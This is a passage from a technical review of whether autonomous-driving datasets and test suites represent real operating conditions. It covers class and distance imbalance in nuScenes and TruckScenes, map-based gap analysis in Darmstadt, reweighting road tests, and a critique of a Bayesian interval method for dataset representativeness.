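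Position in the image raises a similar problem, because traffic is asymmetrical. Diviš and colleagues expected vehicles to appear equally often on both sides of the image, and counted the difference as an imbalance. In TruckScenes, most objects are to the left of the truck, which Fent and colleagues attribute to the German rule that vehicles keep to the right. In Singapore, where about half of the nuScenes scenes were recorded, vehicles drive on the left.

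The vertical imbalance is larger, with 99.8% of objects in the lower half of the image. In A2D2, only two of about 25,000 cars lie in the upper half. Diviš and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to shrink the field of view and speed up the detector. Doing so on the evidence of these datasets alone would be risky, because a vehicle on a steep ramp ahead can appear high in the image, and tests on a dataset with only two cars there would barely reveal the missed detections.

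### Checks on labels and repeated images

Three automatic checks select boxes that may be faulty for a person to review. The first flags any box whose area is zero or larger than the image. The second compares a box's size with its distance, using a curve fitted separately to each class in each dataset. The third flags boxes that overlap heavily. A flagged box may still be correct, since cars parked in a row overlap in the image and a turning truck looks larger than one seen from behind.

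Waymo has the most suspect boxes, but it is also by far the largest dataset. Dividing the number of suspect boxes by the number of small vehicles and pedestrians the study counted gives roughly 0.3% for Waymo, 0.9% for KITTI and 3.3% for nuScenes. Waymo therefore ranks last by raw count but second by rate, behind Lyft.

Another check measures optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels from one image to the next, and flags images in which almost nothing moves, which come from traffic jams and waits at junctions. The paper gives the share of such images in nuScenes as 2.3% in one passage and 9.55% in another. Diviš and colleagues suggest removing them because they repeat the same features. This makes sense for training, but removing them from a test set changes its mix of conditions, and cruise control normally has to handle stop-and-go traffic.

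### Class imbalance

Class imbalance means that some classes have far more examples than others. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many bounding boxes as the rarest, compared with 36 times in KITTI. Part of the difference arises because nuScenes has 23 classes and KITTI has 8, and dividing objects into finer classes produces rarer ones.

To reduce class imbalance, the nuScenes detection benchmark merges similar classes and excludes those with fewer than 10,000 boxes, which leaves ten classes. Wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals and ambulances are among those excluded, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user in the test set without lowering its score. The benchmark also merges "adult" and "child" into "pedestrian", so a safety argument cannot use its results to show whether the detector does worse on children.

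Detectors tend to score badly on rare classes, but rarity is only one reason. The lidar detector PointPillars reached an average precision of 68.4% for cars and 59.7% for pedestrians, the two most common classes, but only 4.1% for construction vehicles and 1.1% for bicycles. The camera detector MonoDIS, which was shown rare classes more often during training, reached 24.5% for bicycles. Caesar and colleagues point out that a thin bicycle frame reflects few laser pulses. When they counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, the PointPillars figure rose to 30%, probably because bicycles elsewhere are mostly parked and partly hidden. Fent and colleagues likewise found that neither the number of examples nor object size was enough to predict detection quality in TruckScenes.

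Imbalance also occurs within a class. A dataset may have a million cars but only four at motorway braking distance, and a table of class totals would not show this.

### Images, objects and independent recordings

The size of a dataset depends on what one counts. Caesar and colleagues selected the material for nuScenes from 84 drives totaling 15 hours.

| Unit in nuScenes | Number |
|---|---|
| Drives | 84 |
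| Scenes of 20 seconds | 1,000 |
| Annotated moments | 40,000 |
| Camera images | 1.4 million |
| Boxes | 1.4 million |

The 1.4 million images come from six cameras, each taking 12 images a second. Annotators labelled two moments per second, so about one in six images has annotations, and a parked car that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene gets 40 boxes. TruckScenes has the same labelling rate, and its objects stay in view for 9.4 seconds on average, which gives about 19 boxes each. Its roughly one million boxes would then come from about 54,000 objects.

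These repeats make comparisons between datasets misleading. Waymo has 12 million boxes, more than eight times as many as nuScenes, mostly because its annotators labelled ten moments per second. Caesar and colleagues found that labels at two per second could be interpolated to ten with little loss. Datasets also define "scene" differently. The million scenes listed for ONCE come with seven million images from seven cameras, so each scene is a single instant.

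For a statistical claim, the number of independent recordings matters most. By the earlier calculation, supporting a miss rate of at most 1% takes 299 independent pedestrians on rainy nights. At 19 boxes each, they would produce about 5,700 boxes. A developer who counted boxes instead of pedestrians would reach 299 after 16 people and think the requirement was met. Night scenes make up 11.6% of the annotated moments in nuScenes, or about 4,600. If the drives contributed equally, these night moments would come from only ten drives, on a few streets with the same lamps.

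The shares also depend on which scenes the dataset makers chose to include. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues picked "interesting" scenes by hand, such as those with busy junctions, rare classes or jaywalkers, and added others to vary the weather and light. Most of the data come from junctions. Fent and colleagues chose their 747 scenes by hand from more than 25 hours of driving. The shares of rain (19.4%) and junctions in nuScenes are therefore not estimates of how often a vehicle meets either.

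Fent and colleagues took care to make the training, validation and test sets of TruckScenes independent. They used an optimisation program to search for a division in which the classes and seven groups of scene tags, such as weather and lighting, were distributed similarly across the sets. The program also maximised the KL divergence between the sets in time and place, which reduces the risk of leaks between them. But it matched each group of tags separately, so it could miss a gap like the one in dataset B.

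### An accuracy score by distance

Average precision calculated over all distances can hide failures at the range that matters. The standard nuScenes score counts objects only up to 50 m away, so it doesn't measure whether a system detects objects early enough to brake from 100 or 130 km/h. For TruckScenes, Fent and colleagues extended the range to 150 m and found that detection got much worse with distance.

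Diviš and colleagues propose calculating the average precision separately on nested parts of the test set and averaging the results:

$$\text{automotive mAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} AP_i$$

$AP_i$ is the average precision on part $i$. The smallest part contains only objects beyond the motorway distance of 92.58 m. If the other two parts begin at 55.11 m and 14 m, objects beyond 92.58 m count in all three parts and objects closer than 14 m count in none, although a pedestrian at 10 m is an obvious danger in a city.

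Averaging also hides some of the differences between distances. A detector with precisions of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10 from the nearest boundary to the farthest has the same mean, 0.35, as one with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The second is clearly better for motorway driving. The separate values are more useful than the mean, but the motorway value could not be calculated for ONCE, Waymo or KITTI. Diviš and colleagues had not yet applied the score to any detector, so they show which distances are missing from the data but not how much this reduces accuracy.

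### Recovering road attributes from GPS traces

A city truck, by contrast, needs room to turn, its trailer cuts across the inside of corners, and low bridges can block its way. Few datasets label roundabouts or road widths, but many record the vehicle's position, which Kroth and colleagues use to look up the roads on a map.

They sort the attributes of a recording into six layers that describe the surroundings, plus the vehicle and the driving scenarios. For each, they judge how easy it is to find in an existing dataset and to plan for in a new recording.

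| Attribute group | Available in existing datasets | Can be planned | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road network and traffic guidance | High | Very high | OpenStreetMap |
| Roadside structures | Medium | High | OpenStreetMap |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Low | Low | None |
| Moving objects | Very high | Low | None |
| Weather and light | Medium | Medium | Open-Meteo |
| Digital information | Low | High | None |
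| Recording vehicle and sensors | Very high | Very high | None |
| Driving scenarios | High | Low | None |

OpenStreetMap, a public map maintained by volunteers, represents a place such as a crossing as a node, a stretch of road as a way, and a group of these as a relation. Each has tags, such as a road's width or the maximum permitted vehicle height. The procedure extracts the GPS coordinates from a dataset, converts them to a common format and queries Overpass, a search service for OpenStreetMap, for nearby map elements. It saves the results to a file, which Kroth and colleagues use to count roundabouts and other features. The map can be wrong or out of date. A roundabout built after the recording would also be wrongly counted as part of the dataset unless the query specified an older version of the map.

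Weather is harder to recover. Open-Meteo, a public archive, estimates past weather from meteorological models, so it may miss a local shower that wetted the windscreen during one 20-second scene. Looking up the weather also requires the recording time, and the timestamps in TruckScenes were altered to protect privacy. Users can find the roads on a map, but they cannot reliably match a scene to the weather archive and have to rely on the annotators' weather tags.

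### Roundabouts, tram crossings and narrow junctions in Darmstadt

Kroth and colleagues defined the target area as a circle of 10 km radius around Luisenplatz, the square at the centre of Darmstadt. After they removed footpaths and roads closed to trucks, 19,981 road segments remained. They searched for roundabouts and found 66 segments, which they merged into 33 roundabouts. The same kind of search found four roundabouts in nuScenes (three in Boston and one in Singapore) and ten in TruckScenes.

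The circle also contains 49 places where tram tracks cross a road open to trucks, most of them in the neighbouring town of Griesheim. Kroth and colleagues compared the widths of the two roads that meet at junctions. Most junctions leave enough room, but at some both roads are close to 2.5 m wide. Kroth and colleagues give no figures for tram crossings or road widths in nuScenes or TruckScenes, so only the roundabouts allow a comparison.

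The narrow junctions need checking on site. European rules allow trucks to be up to about 2.55 m wide, and a truck of that width would not fit on a 2.5 m road. Either the width tags are wrong or trucks don't go there. The analysis also leaves out an unknown number of junctions where one or both roads have no width on the map.

The truck-access filter causes errors in both directions. It removes roads that trucks may enter only to make deliveries or reach an address, which city delivery trucks need. It also keeps roads with no recorded truck restriction, even if one exists.

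### What a count of places can show

The roundabout counts compare two collections of short recordings, nuScenes (4) and TruckScenes (10), with a complete map of the Darmstadt circle (33). The circle covers 314 km². By Fent and colleagues' measure, which counts the area within 150 m of the recording vehicle, TruckScenes covers 100 km² and nuScenes 4 km². Darmstadt and TruckScenes therefore both have about 10 roundabouts per 100 km², and nuScenes has 100. These densities are no better as a measure of representativeness, because the recorded areas follow roads while the circle includes fields and forest. But dividing by area changes the ranking, moving nuScenes from last to first.

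None of these figures measures exposure, which is how often a truck would drive through a roundabout in operation. Suppose a delivery truck passes through each of two roundabouts ten times a day and never visits the other 31. A dataset with many passes through those two would match the truck's target distribution better than one with a single pass through each of the 33. Kroth and colleagues do not count passes in the datasets or on any truck's route. Fleet logs could supply the route counts, but national statistics are too coarse for the route of one truck.

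The counts are better evidence of completeness. If a truck must handle tram crossings and its dataset has none, the gap is clear even without frequency data. Whether ten examples of roundabouts are enough depends on how much they differ in size, number of lanes and view from the cab. Fent and colleagues describe TruckScenes as representing long-haul trucking and not other kinds of haulage, so they had already stated the limit that makes it a poor fit for city deliveries.

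### Planning new recordings from the gaps

Kroth and colleagues propose a cycle in which developers describe the scenarios they need, compare them with existing data, select places where the missing features occur, record there, and check the result for remaining gaps. Developers can easily choose roundabouts, cobbled streets and tram crossings from a map in advance, and can use a forecast to wait for rain. They have to record roadworks and the behaviour of other road users as they encounter them.

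A single drive can fill several gaps in the data. Abbaspour and colleagues treat planning as a sequence of decisions, with the aim of covering as many requirements as possible, in combination, over the fewest kilometres. Recording each of the 33 roundabouts by day and by night, in both dry and wet weather, would take 132 passes. A route that links roundabouts to tram crossings would reduce the driving. An error rate measured on such a collection would need to be reweighted to match the truck's normal mix of roads.

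The season in which data were recorded matters as well as the route. *TruckDrive* (2026), a dataset of motorway driving by heavy trucks, contains 3,828 sequences recorded over two years, but 48% of the data come from autumn, 32% from winter, 15% from spring and only 5% from summer. The total variation distance between these shares and those of a truck that works equally in all seasons is 0.30. The dataset's largest weather category, at 80%, combines sunny, cloudy and overcast conditions, so readers cannot tell from the published shares how often low sun shone into the cameras. Adding more autumn driving would not solve either problem.

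Kroth and colleagues have recorded selected places in Darmstadt with a truck and published a sample in August 2026, but they have not trained a detector on the recordings. The counts alone therefore do not establish their conclusion that current datasets are insufficient for developing truck perception in cities. A direct test would be to train one detector on existing data and another on the same data plus the new roundabout recordings, then compare which objects each misses at roundabouts absent from both training sets.

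## Road tests compared with traffic, map and weather statistics

A map of Darmstadt shows where a truck could meet a roundabout but not how often it will. When engineers have no record of all operation, they estimate such frequencies by combining statistics collected for other purposes. Maps give the length of each kind of road, weather services report the hours of rain, traffic counters record the number of vehicles passing a point, and police records give the number of accidents. Each source uses a different unit, and the choice of unit can change the target distribution.

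### Road length, kilometres driven and hours

Kaiser, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains*, calculated how much of one long trip an automated driving system limited to motorways could drive. The route runs from Aachen via Berlin to a town south of Munich, at no more than 120 km/h. A system that could handle every stretch of motorway would cover almost 98% of the distance but only about 93% of the time. The other roads total about 25 km and take roughly three quarters of an hour. A dataset that reflects this trip should therefore take about 2% of its material from these roads if measured by distance, or about 7% if measured by time.

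The share of rain also depends on the unit. Suppose a region has motorways on a dry plain and country roads in wetter hills (all figures here are invented). It rains 6% of the time on the plain and 12% in the hills. Motorways make up 10% of the road length but carry half of the kilometres driven. Cars average 100 km/h on the motorways and 50 km/h on the country roads. The region's share of rain is the average of 6% and 12%, weighted by each road type's share in the chosen unit.

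| Unit | Motorways | Hill roads | Share in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road length | 10% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Kilometres driven | 50% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Hours driven | 33% | 67% | 10.0% |
| Hours driven, if rain slows cars by 20% | 33% | 67% | 12.2% |

A camera that records at a fixed rate produces images in proportion to time. If rain slows traffic, a test car that drove exactly like other cars would have rain in 12.2% of its images. Engineers who compared this share with a target based on kilometres would wrongly conclude that the images contained too much rain. They could avoid the error by keeping one image for every ten metres driven, or by converting the target to hours.

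The unit should match the claim in the assurance case. A limit on dangerous failures per hour requires data in hours, and a comparison with human accident rates per kilometre requires data in kilometres driven. Road length suits neither claim, because a kilometre of empty lane counts as much as a kilometre of busy motorway, but it is useful to buyers who want to know what part of the network a system can use.

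### Adding roads and weather to recorded drives

*Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein, 2022) proposes a framework for comparing recorded drives with several outside sources. The framework was developed in Hi-Drive, a European project that aims to extend the ODDs of automated vehicles. Hiller's doctoral thesis, *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data* (2024), describes a three-stage framework.

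In the first stage, Hiller builds the reference from OpenStreetMap and data from the German weather service. He weights the map data by distance and matches the map and weather data to traffic volumes and accident records. The second stage adds the same attributes to the recorded drives. A map-matching algorithm assigns each drive to roads on the map, and a lookup adds the weather. Using the same sources for the reference and the recordings keeps the definitions consistent, so a road that counts as two-lane in one also counts as two-lane in the other. However, an error in the map affects both, so the comparison may not reveal it.

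The third stage compares the recordings with the reference, either for single values, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, or for combinations, such as that limit on a two-lane motorway in rain. The comparison shows which conditions are over- or under-represented. Hiller then formulates an optimisation problem to find how many more kilometres a team must record to balance the dataset.

Dataset A from the worked example illustrates a simple version of this calculation. If it covered 10,000 km of driving, 7,800 km would be on clear days, which should make up only 58% of the total. To reach that share without discarding anything, the team would have to extend the dataset to about 13,450 km. The additional 3,450 km would consist of 610 km on rainy days, 1,860 km on clear nights and 980 km on rainy nights.

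This approach requires much more driving if a team has deliberately collected extra data on a rare condition. If 2,000 of the 10,000 km had been on rainy nights, the team would need 25,000 km in total to bring the share of rainy-night driving down to 8%. It would be better to keep the extra rainy-night data and give it less weight when estimating an average.

Matching the data to accidents gives a different target share for each condition. If rain doubles the accident rate per kilometre, the 9% of kilometres driven in rain account for 16.5% of accidents. Raising rain to that share of the dataset makes sense if detectors have trouble in the same conditions as people. But people also crash because they are tired or drunk, and a detector may fail on a dry, empty road because an object is missing from its training data. Human accident records can therefore help identify conditions that need more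 data, but a low accident rate is a poor reason to collect less.

### Weighting a biased sample of road tests

Developers also test complete vehicles in ordinary traffic, and *Statistical consideration of the representativeness of open road tests* (Langner et al., 2023) examines how representative such drives are. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the paper defines representativeness as a statistical distance between the road-test data and reference statistics for the target ODD. This definition treats the reference statistics as a reliable substitute for the real operating conditions, so errors in them directly affect the distance.

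Langner (2025), in *Global-optimale, datengetriebene Applikation längs- und querführender Fahrfunktionen*, a dissertation on tuning driver assistance systems, argues that any amount of road testing a company can afford is a biased sample of traffic as a whole. His evaluation shows how this bias and differences between countries distort the results of small samples, so engineers may choose settings that suit their test roads better than their customers' roads. To correct the bias, he divides recorded drives into sections, sorts them into cells by their attributes, and weights the cells to match the whole population of traffic. His prototype tunes a system that adjusts a car's speed ahead of bends. The tuning is for comfort and handling rather than perception, but a detector's test results can be weighted in the same way.

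Each recording from cell $k$ receives the weight $p_k/q_k$, its share in operation divided by its share in the data. In dataset A, a recording from a clear day has a weight of 0.74 and one from a rainy night a weight of 8. The average then reflects the operating mix, but it becomes less precise. If results vary equally within every cell, $n$ independent recordings are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k p_k^2/q_k}$$

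recordings drawn in the right proportions. For dataset A, 1,000 recordings are worth about 600. Only ten of them come from rainy nights, so one unusual drive among the ten can noticeably shift the overall result.

Weighting cannot correct dataset B, because it has no rainy nights. Langner's method substitutes values for missing cells. For a detector, engineers could estimate the error rate on rainy nights from its results on rainy days and clear nights. This assumes that the combination of rain and darkness causes no additional errors, which a test on rainy nights should check.

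### Generated scenarios and one car's recordings

*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) uses driving data to capture how hard the car ahead brakes, which maps and weather archives do not show. It generates new test scenarios from this information and measures how closely these scenarios resemble real ones. The data are 63 hours of recordings from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty drivers followed a set route, mostly on motorways. The recordings contain 1,150 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead slows down and 289 in which another vehicle cuts in.

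A braking scenario consists of 53 numbers: the leading vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the time gap to it, and the duration. A few hundred examples are far too few to estimate a joint distribution of 53 numbers. Singular value decomposition reduces them by finding the patterns in which the scenarios differ most. It approximates scenario $i$ as

$$\mathbf{x}_i \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j v_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

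where $\mathbf{x}_i$ contains the 53 numbers after scaling, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is their average over all scenarios, $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the $j$-th pattern, $\sigma_j$ measures how much that pattern varies, and $v_{ij}$ is its strength in scenario $i$. Four patterns account for 90.4% of the variance in the braking scenarios. For cut-ins, which take 103 numbers to describe, de Gelder and colleagues settled on three patterns, which account for 84.5%. The approximation keeps the average deceleration but smooths out details of how it changes.

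Each braking scenario is now a point with four coordinates. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every point and averages the curves to get a smooth joint distribution. To generate a scenario, the program picks a recorded one at random, shifts its four coordinates by an amount drawn from the bell curve, and converts them back into accelerations, speed, gap and duration.

De Gelder and colleagues generated 10,000 scenarios of each kind from 80% of the recorded ones and compared them with the remaining 20%. They used the Wasserstein distance, which can compare two sets of examples without any bins. Copying the training scenarios scores well on this distance although it adds no variety, so they included a penalty:

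$$M = W(Z,G) + \beta\,\big[W(Z,G) - W(X,G)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the set of generated scenarios, $X$ the recorded scenarios used to generate them, $Z$ the held-out ones, and $W$ the distance between two sets. The penalty grows when $G$ is closer to $X$ than to $Z$. With $\beta = 0.25$, copying the braking scenarios scores 0.97, and the proposed method scores 0.84 (lower is better).

| How the scenarios are generated | Braking | Cut-in |
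|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the data, kernel density, joint distribution | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| The same, with the patterns treated as independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Patterns from the data, normal distribution | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed formulas for the vehicles' motion, best variant | 2.31 | 1.67 |

Ignoring the dependence between patterns clearly worsens the braking scenarios but slightly improves the cut-in scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues take this to mean that independence is acceptable for the three cut-in patterns. It may also mean that 231 cut-ins were too few to estimate the dependence well.

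These scores depend on how the numbers are scaled and have no fixed maximum, so they can rank methods for one kind of scenario but cannot show that 0.84 is close enough for a safety claim. To check the measure against a known true distribution, de Gelder and colleagues created one with their own generator. With a large sample from that distribution as the reference, the penalty raised the correlation between the measure and the actual distance from 0.974 to 0.992 for braking and from 0.824 to 0.987 for cut-ins. This check is easier for the method than real traffic would be, because the generated distribution has the same smooth form as the scenarios under test.

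They also acknowledge not knowing why 0.25 is a suitable weight for the penalty. If the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, the method is unlikely to generate any. The other vehicles in the scenarios follow fixed paths and cannot react to the automated car.

A more basic problem is that the held-out scenarios come from the same car, drivers and route as the training scenarios. A low score shows that the generated scenarios resemble this recording, but gives little evidence that they resemble driving on other roads or in other countries. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a shared source can hide biases common to both sides of a comparison. Hiller's outside statistics avoid this problem for roads and weather, but they contain no braking manoeuvres.

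### Joint frequencies from separate totals

Outside sources often give only marginal distributions, which do not determine the joint distribution, as dataset B showed. In an example from Kaiser and colleagues, 30% of driving is on motorways and 20% is at night, but perhaps only 3% is on motorways at night, because many people avoid motorways after dark. They say that finding the joint distribution takes only established mathematics, but it also requires data in which the two attributes were observed together.

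Iterative proportional fitting, a standard statistical method, can estimate a joint distribution from a small set of joint observations and the two marginal distributions. It scales the rows of a table of the observations so that their totals match one marginal distribution, then scales the columns to match the other, and repeats both steps until the table stops changing.

| | Hours in the log | Share after fitting |
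|---|---|---|
| Motorway, day | 520 | 27% |
| Motorway, night | 60 | 3% |
| Other roads, day | 315 | 53% |
| Other roads, night | 105 | 17% |

The fleet used motorways far more than the average driver, and the fitting corrects this. However, it keeps the log's odds ratio, a measure of association. The odds of driving at night are about 2.9 times as high on other roads as on motorways. If the fleet avoids motorways at night only because its depot is in a city, the 3% figure is wrong even though both totals are right. A cell with no hours in the log also stays empty, however common those conditions are in traffic.

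Engineers without a log that records the attributes together can instead state which attributes depend on each other. In their numerical example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic density depend on time of day. This reduces the number of frequencies needed for 32 cells from 31 to eight, but every link left out becomes an assumption of independence. Their illustrative figures imply adverse weather 30% of the time and night 35% of the time. Because the model has no link between the two, it gives adverse weather at night a share of 10.5%. That would be too low in a valley where fog forms mostly at night. They recommend varying such assumptions to see how much the result changes.

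### Sources from different hours and years

A correct weather average can still misstate how much traffic drives in rain if it covers the wrong period. Suppose it rains 15% of the time during four busy afternoon hours and 5% of the time during the other twenty, and the busy hours carry 40% of the day's traffic. The daily average in a weather archive would be 6.7%, but 9% of the traffic drives in rain. Multiplying annual rainfall statistics by annual traffic volumes misses this overlap between rain and heavy traffic, so engineers need weather and traffic data for the same hours and places.

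The period a dataset covers also matters. A thirty-year weather archive describes the climate, but a traffic count from one year may reflect unusual conditions, such as a dry summer or a closed motorway. Maps change between editions, and some conditions change too fast for any map to record. Kaiser and colleagues mention electronic signs that impose a speed limit only at certain times, so the same stretch of motorway can be inside a system's ODD in the morning and outside it in the afternoon.

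Traffic also changes after a system enters service. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) call for continued data collection because new forms of transport alter the scenarios a vehicle meets, and they suggest using data from in-service monitoring. A target distribution therefore needs a date, because a dataset that matched traffic at launch may no longer match it a few years later.

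### A system that does not drive like the average car

Traffic statistics describe everybody's driving, but an assurance case concerns the driving a particular system does. Let $t_k$ be the share of traffic in condition $k$ and $a_k$ the fraction of that traffic for which the system would be switched on. The target distribution for the system is then

$$p_k = \frac{t_k a_k}{\sum_j t_j a_j}$$

If 9% of all traffic kilometres are in rain and drivers use the system half as often in rain as in dry weather, only 4.7% of the system's kilometres are in rain. A robotaxi that works through the night, however, drives a larger share of its kilometres in the dark than average traffic does.

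The ODD sets only an upper limit on how much drivers will use a system. For the route through Berlin, Kaiser and colleagues also considered a system that cannot merge when its lane ends. About 10.0 of the 10.8 motorway hours would remain inside its ODD, but the driver would have to take over 258 times, and the longest uninterrupted stretch would last just over ten minutes. Many drivers would probably stop switching it back on, especially in dense traffic.

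Before launch, engineers have to estimate $a_k$ from a similar product or a trial. If drivers' rate of use in rain could be anywhere from a quarter of their rate at other times to the same rate, rain could make up between 2.4% and 9% of the system's kilometres, and the distance between dataset and target would also be a range.

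## When operating data are scarce: an interval instead of a single figure

A target distribution is also uncertain when engineers have only a few dozen logged drives from the area where the system will work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, combine a log like this with prior knowledge, such as an expert's estimate or the traffic and weather statistics described above, and report the distance between dataset and operation as an interval. The calculation is simple and useful, but in their published example they seem to have used the dataset's own counts as the record of operation, so the tiny distances they report are not evidence that the dataset matches operation.

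### Combining a prior estimate with a small log

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues introduce the idea with a coin that lands heads five times and tails seven times. An analyst who expects a fair coin can express this belief by adding three imaginary heads and three imaginary tails to the real ones. The estimated chance of heads is then 8/18, or 0.44. If the analyst is unsure how to split the six imaginary tosses and allows two to four of them to be heads, the estimate runs from 7/18 to 9/18, or 0.39 to 0.50. The paper gives 0.48 as the upper end, apparently by mistake. Statisticians call such a range of starting beliefs an imprecise prior.

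For driving conditions, the coin's two sides become the cells. Let $p_k$ be the unknown share of cell $k$ in operation and $c_k$ the number of logged drives in that cell, out of $n$ drives. If the drives are independent draws from operation, the counts follow the multinomial distribution:

$$P(c \mid p) = \frac{n!}{\prod_k c_k!}\prod_k p_k^{c_k}$$

The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density to every possible set of shares that add up to 1. It has a mean $y_k$ for each cell, the share the analyst expects, and a strength $n_0$, which measures confidence in those expectations:

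$$f(p) \propto \prod_k p_k^{\,n_0 y_k - 1}$$

Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the updated distribution (the posterior) is again a Dirichlet distribution, with $n_0 y_k + c_k$ in place of $n_0 y_k$. Its mean is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{n_0 y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

The strength $n_0$ therefore works as a number of imaginary drives. With $n_0 = 20$ and 40 real drives, the expert's estimate has a weight of one third in the result.

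Suppose an expert expects the operating mix from the four-cell example in the first section, but a log of 40 drives (invented counts) contains more rain than expected.

| Cell | Expert's estimate | Drives in log | Posterior mean, $n_0 = 5$ | Posterior mean, $n_0 = 20$ | Dataset A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 58% | 20 | 50.9% | 52.7% | 78% |
| Day, rain | 12% | 6 | 14.7% | 14.0% | 10% |
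| Night, clear | 22% | 8 | 20.2% | 20.7% | 11% |
| Night, rain | 8% | 6 | 14.2% | 12.7% | 1% |

The total variation distance between dataset A and operation is 0.27 with the weaker prior and 0.25 with the stronger one. Against the expert's estimate alone, it is 0.20. The method also accepts a range for the prior mean. If the expert could say only that between 50 and 65% of days are clear, the interval would widen to 0.23–0.28.

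### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 0.25 to 0.27 understates the uncertainty left by a log of 40 drives. It reflects only the uncertainty about $n_0$, because the calculation above uses only the mean of the posterior. With $n_0 = 5$, the true share of clear days could plausibly lie anywhere from 37 to 65% (a 95% interval), and this alone would let the distance range from about 0.13 to 0.41. Engineers would need about 400 independent drives to know the share of clear days to within five percentage points.

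Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues derive bounds for the full posterior in their theorem, but they calculate their distances from posterior means, which they describe as an illustration. They read a wide interval as a sign that more operating data are needed. However, a narrow interval does not show that there are enough data, because if the shares in the log had exactly matched those the expert expected, every value of $n_0$ would give the same distance and the interval would have zero width, even with very few drives.

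They also calculate the distance only at the two ends of the range for $n_0$, arguing that the smallest and largest distances must occur there. The largest does, but the smallest may occur in between. Suppose 20% of a dataset shows rain, an expert expects rain on 10% of drives, and 12 of 40 logged drives (30%) were in rain. If $n_0$ ranges from 20 to 60, the distances at the ends are 0.033 and 0.020, but at $n_0 = 40$ the posterior mean is 20% and the distance is zero. This error doesn't affect a safety argument, which depends on the largest distance.

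They suggest that an analyst with no credible information could give every cell the same prior share. This choice is not fully neutral, because it depends on how the conditions are divided into bins. If "clear" and "adverse" are the only weather values, bad weather gets a 50% share. Splitting "adverse" into rain and fog raises that to 67%, without any new information about the climate.

### A scenario suite with extra bad weather

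The dataset in the published 32-cell example is a synthetic suite of 1,600 test scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave more weight to difficult conditions, as developers of automated vehicles often do, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. The last two columns below are calculated from their published probabilities and weighting factors.

| Condition | Weighting factor | Share in the prior | Share in the suite |
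|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse weather | 1.4 | 30% | 38% |
| Urban road | 1.3 | 40% | 46% |
| Night | 1.25 | 35% | 40% |
| Heavy traffic | 1.2 | 40% | 45% |
| At most 50 km/h | 1.15 | 44% | 49% |

The differences are larger in some of the 32 cells. For example, the prior implies about 27 scenarios that combine all five difficult conditions, but the suite contains about 51. The paper calls this a controlled mismatch and presents the example as a way to measure it.

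With $n_0$ from 5 to 20, the reported total variation distance ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the suite is "highly representative of the inferred TOD", with an overall mismatch below 0.5%. Even at 0.0045, replacing fewer than eight of the 1,600 scenarios would give a perfect match, which is hard to reconcile with 24 surplus scenarios in a single cell.

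### The suite compared with itself

The paper gives no counts from operation. Its only counts are those of the suite, and it describes a stronger prior as pulling the estimate away from the observed scenario frequencies. If the suite's counts did serve as the operating log, then $c_k = n q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of cell $k$ in the suite, and the difference between estimate and suite becomes

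$$\hat p_k - q_k = \frac{n_0 y_k + n q_k}{n_0 + n} - q_k = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n}\,(y_k - q_k)$$

The reported distance would then be the distance between the prior and the suite, multiplied by $n_0/(n_0 + 1600)$. This factor is 0.3% for $n_0 = 5$ and 1.2% for $n_0 = 20$.

The reported distances follow this pattern closely. Dividing each by its factor should give the same number every time, and it does.

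| $n_0$ | Reported distance | Factor $n_0/(n_0+1600)$ | Implied distance, prior to suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.366 |

A fourth value, 0.0031 for $n_0 = 15$, does not fit the pattern, which would give 0.0034. A separate operating log could produce the same scaling only if its proportions nearly matched the suite's.

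In this set-up, no suite can score badly. The factor limits the score to at most 0.012 at $n_0 = 20$, so even 1,600 copies of a single scenario would appear to match operation to within about 1%. Adding scenarios in the same proportions would also improve the score. A suite ten times as large could score at most 0.0012.

A direct comparison between the prior and the suite avoids the problem. Recalculated from the printed probabilities and weighting factors, the distance is 0.106, so about 170 of the 1,600 scenarios would have to change. (The distance is 0.119 if the factors apply to whole cells instead of within each conditional table.) Neither this figure nor the implied 0.366, which is more than three times as large, appears in the paper. A uniform prior would not explain the gap, since its distance from the suite is 0.21. The original calculation may have used inputs other than the printed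 ones. With the printed inputs, the reported interval would have been 0.0003 to 0.0013.

The example therefore shows how a range of prior strengths produces a range of distances. It gives no evidence that the suite is representative. It also doesn't support the paper's claim to have shown how the method separates deliberate oversampling from uncertainty about operation, because the oversampling barely appears in the result.

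### A separate record of operation

Using the suite's counts also breaks the method's assumption that each observation is an independent draw from operation, because engineers chose the suite's scenarios for their difficulty. Real logs can break the assumption too, for instance when one driver makes ten trips on the same wet evening.

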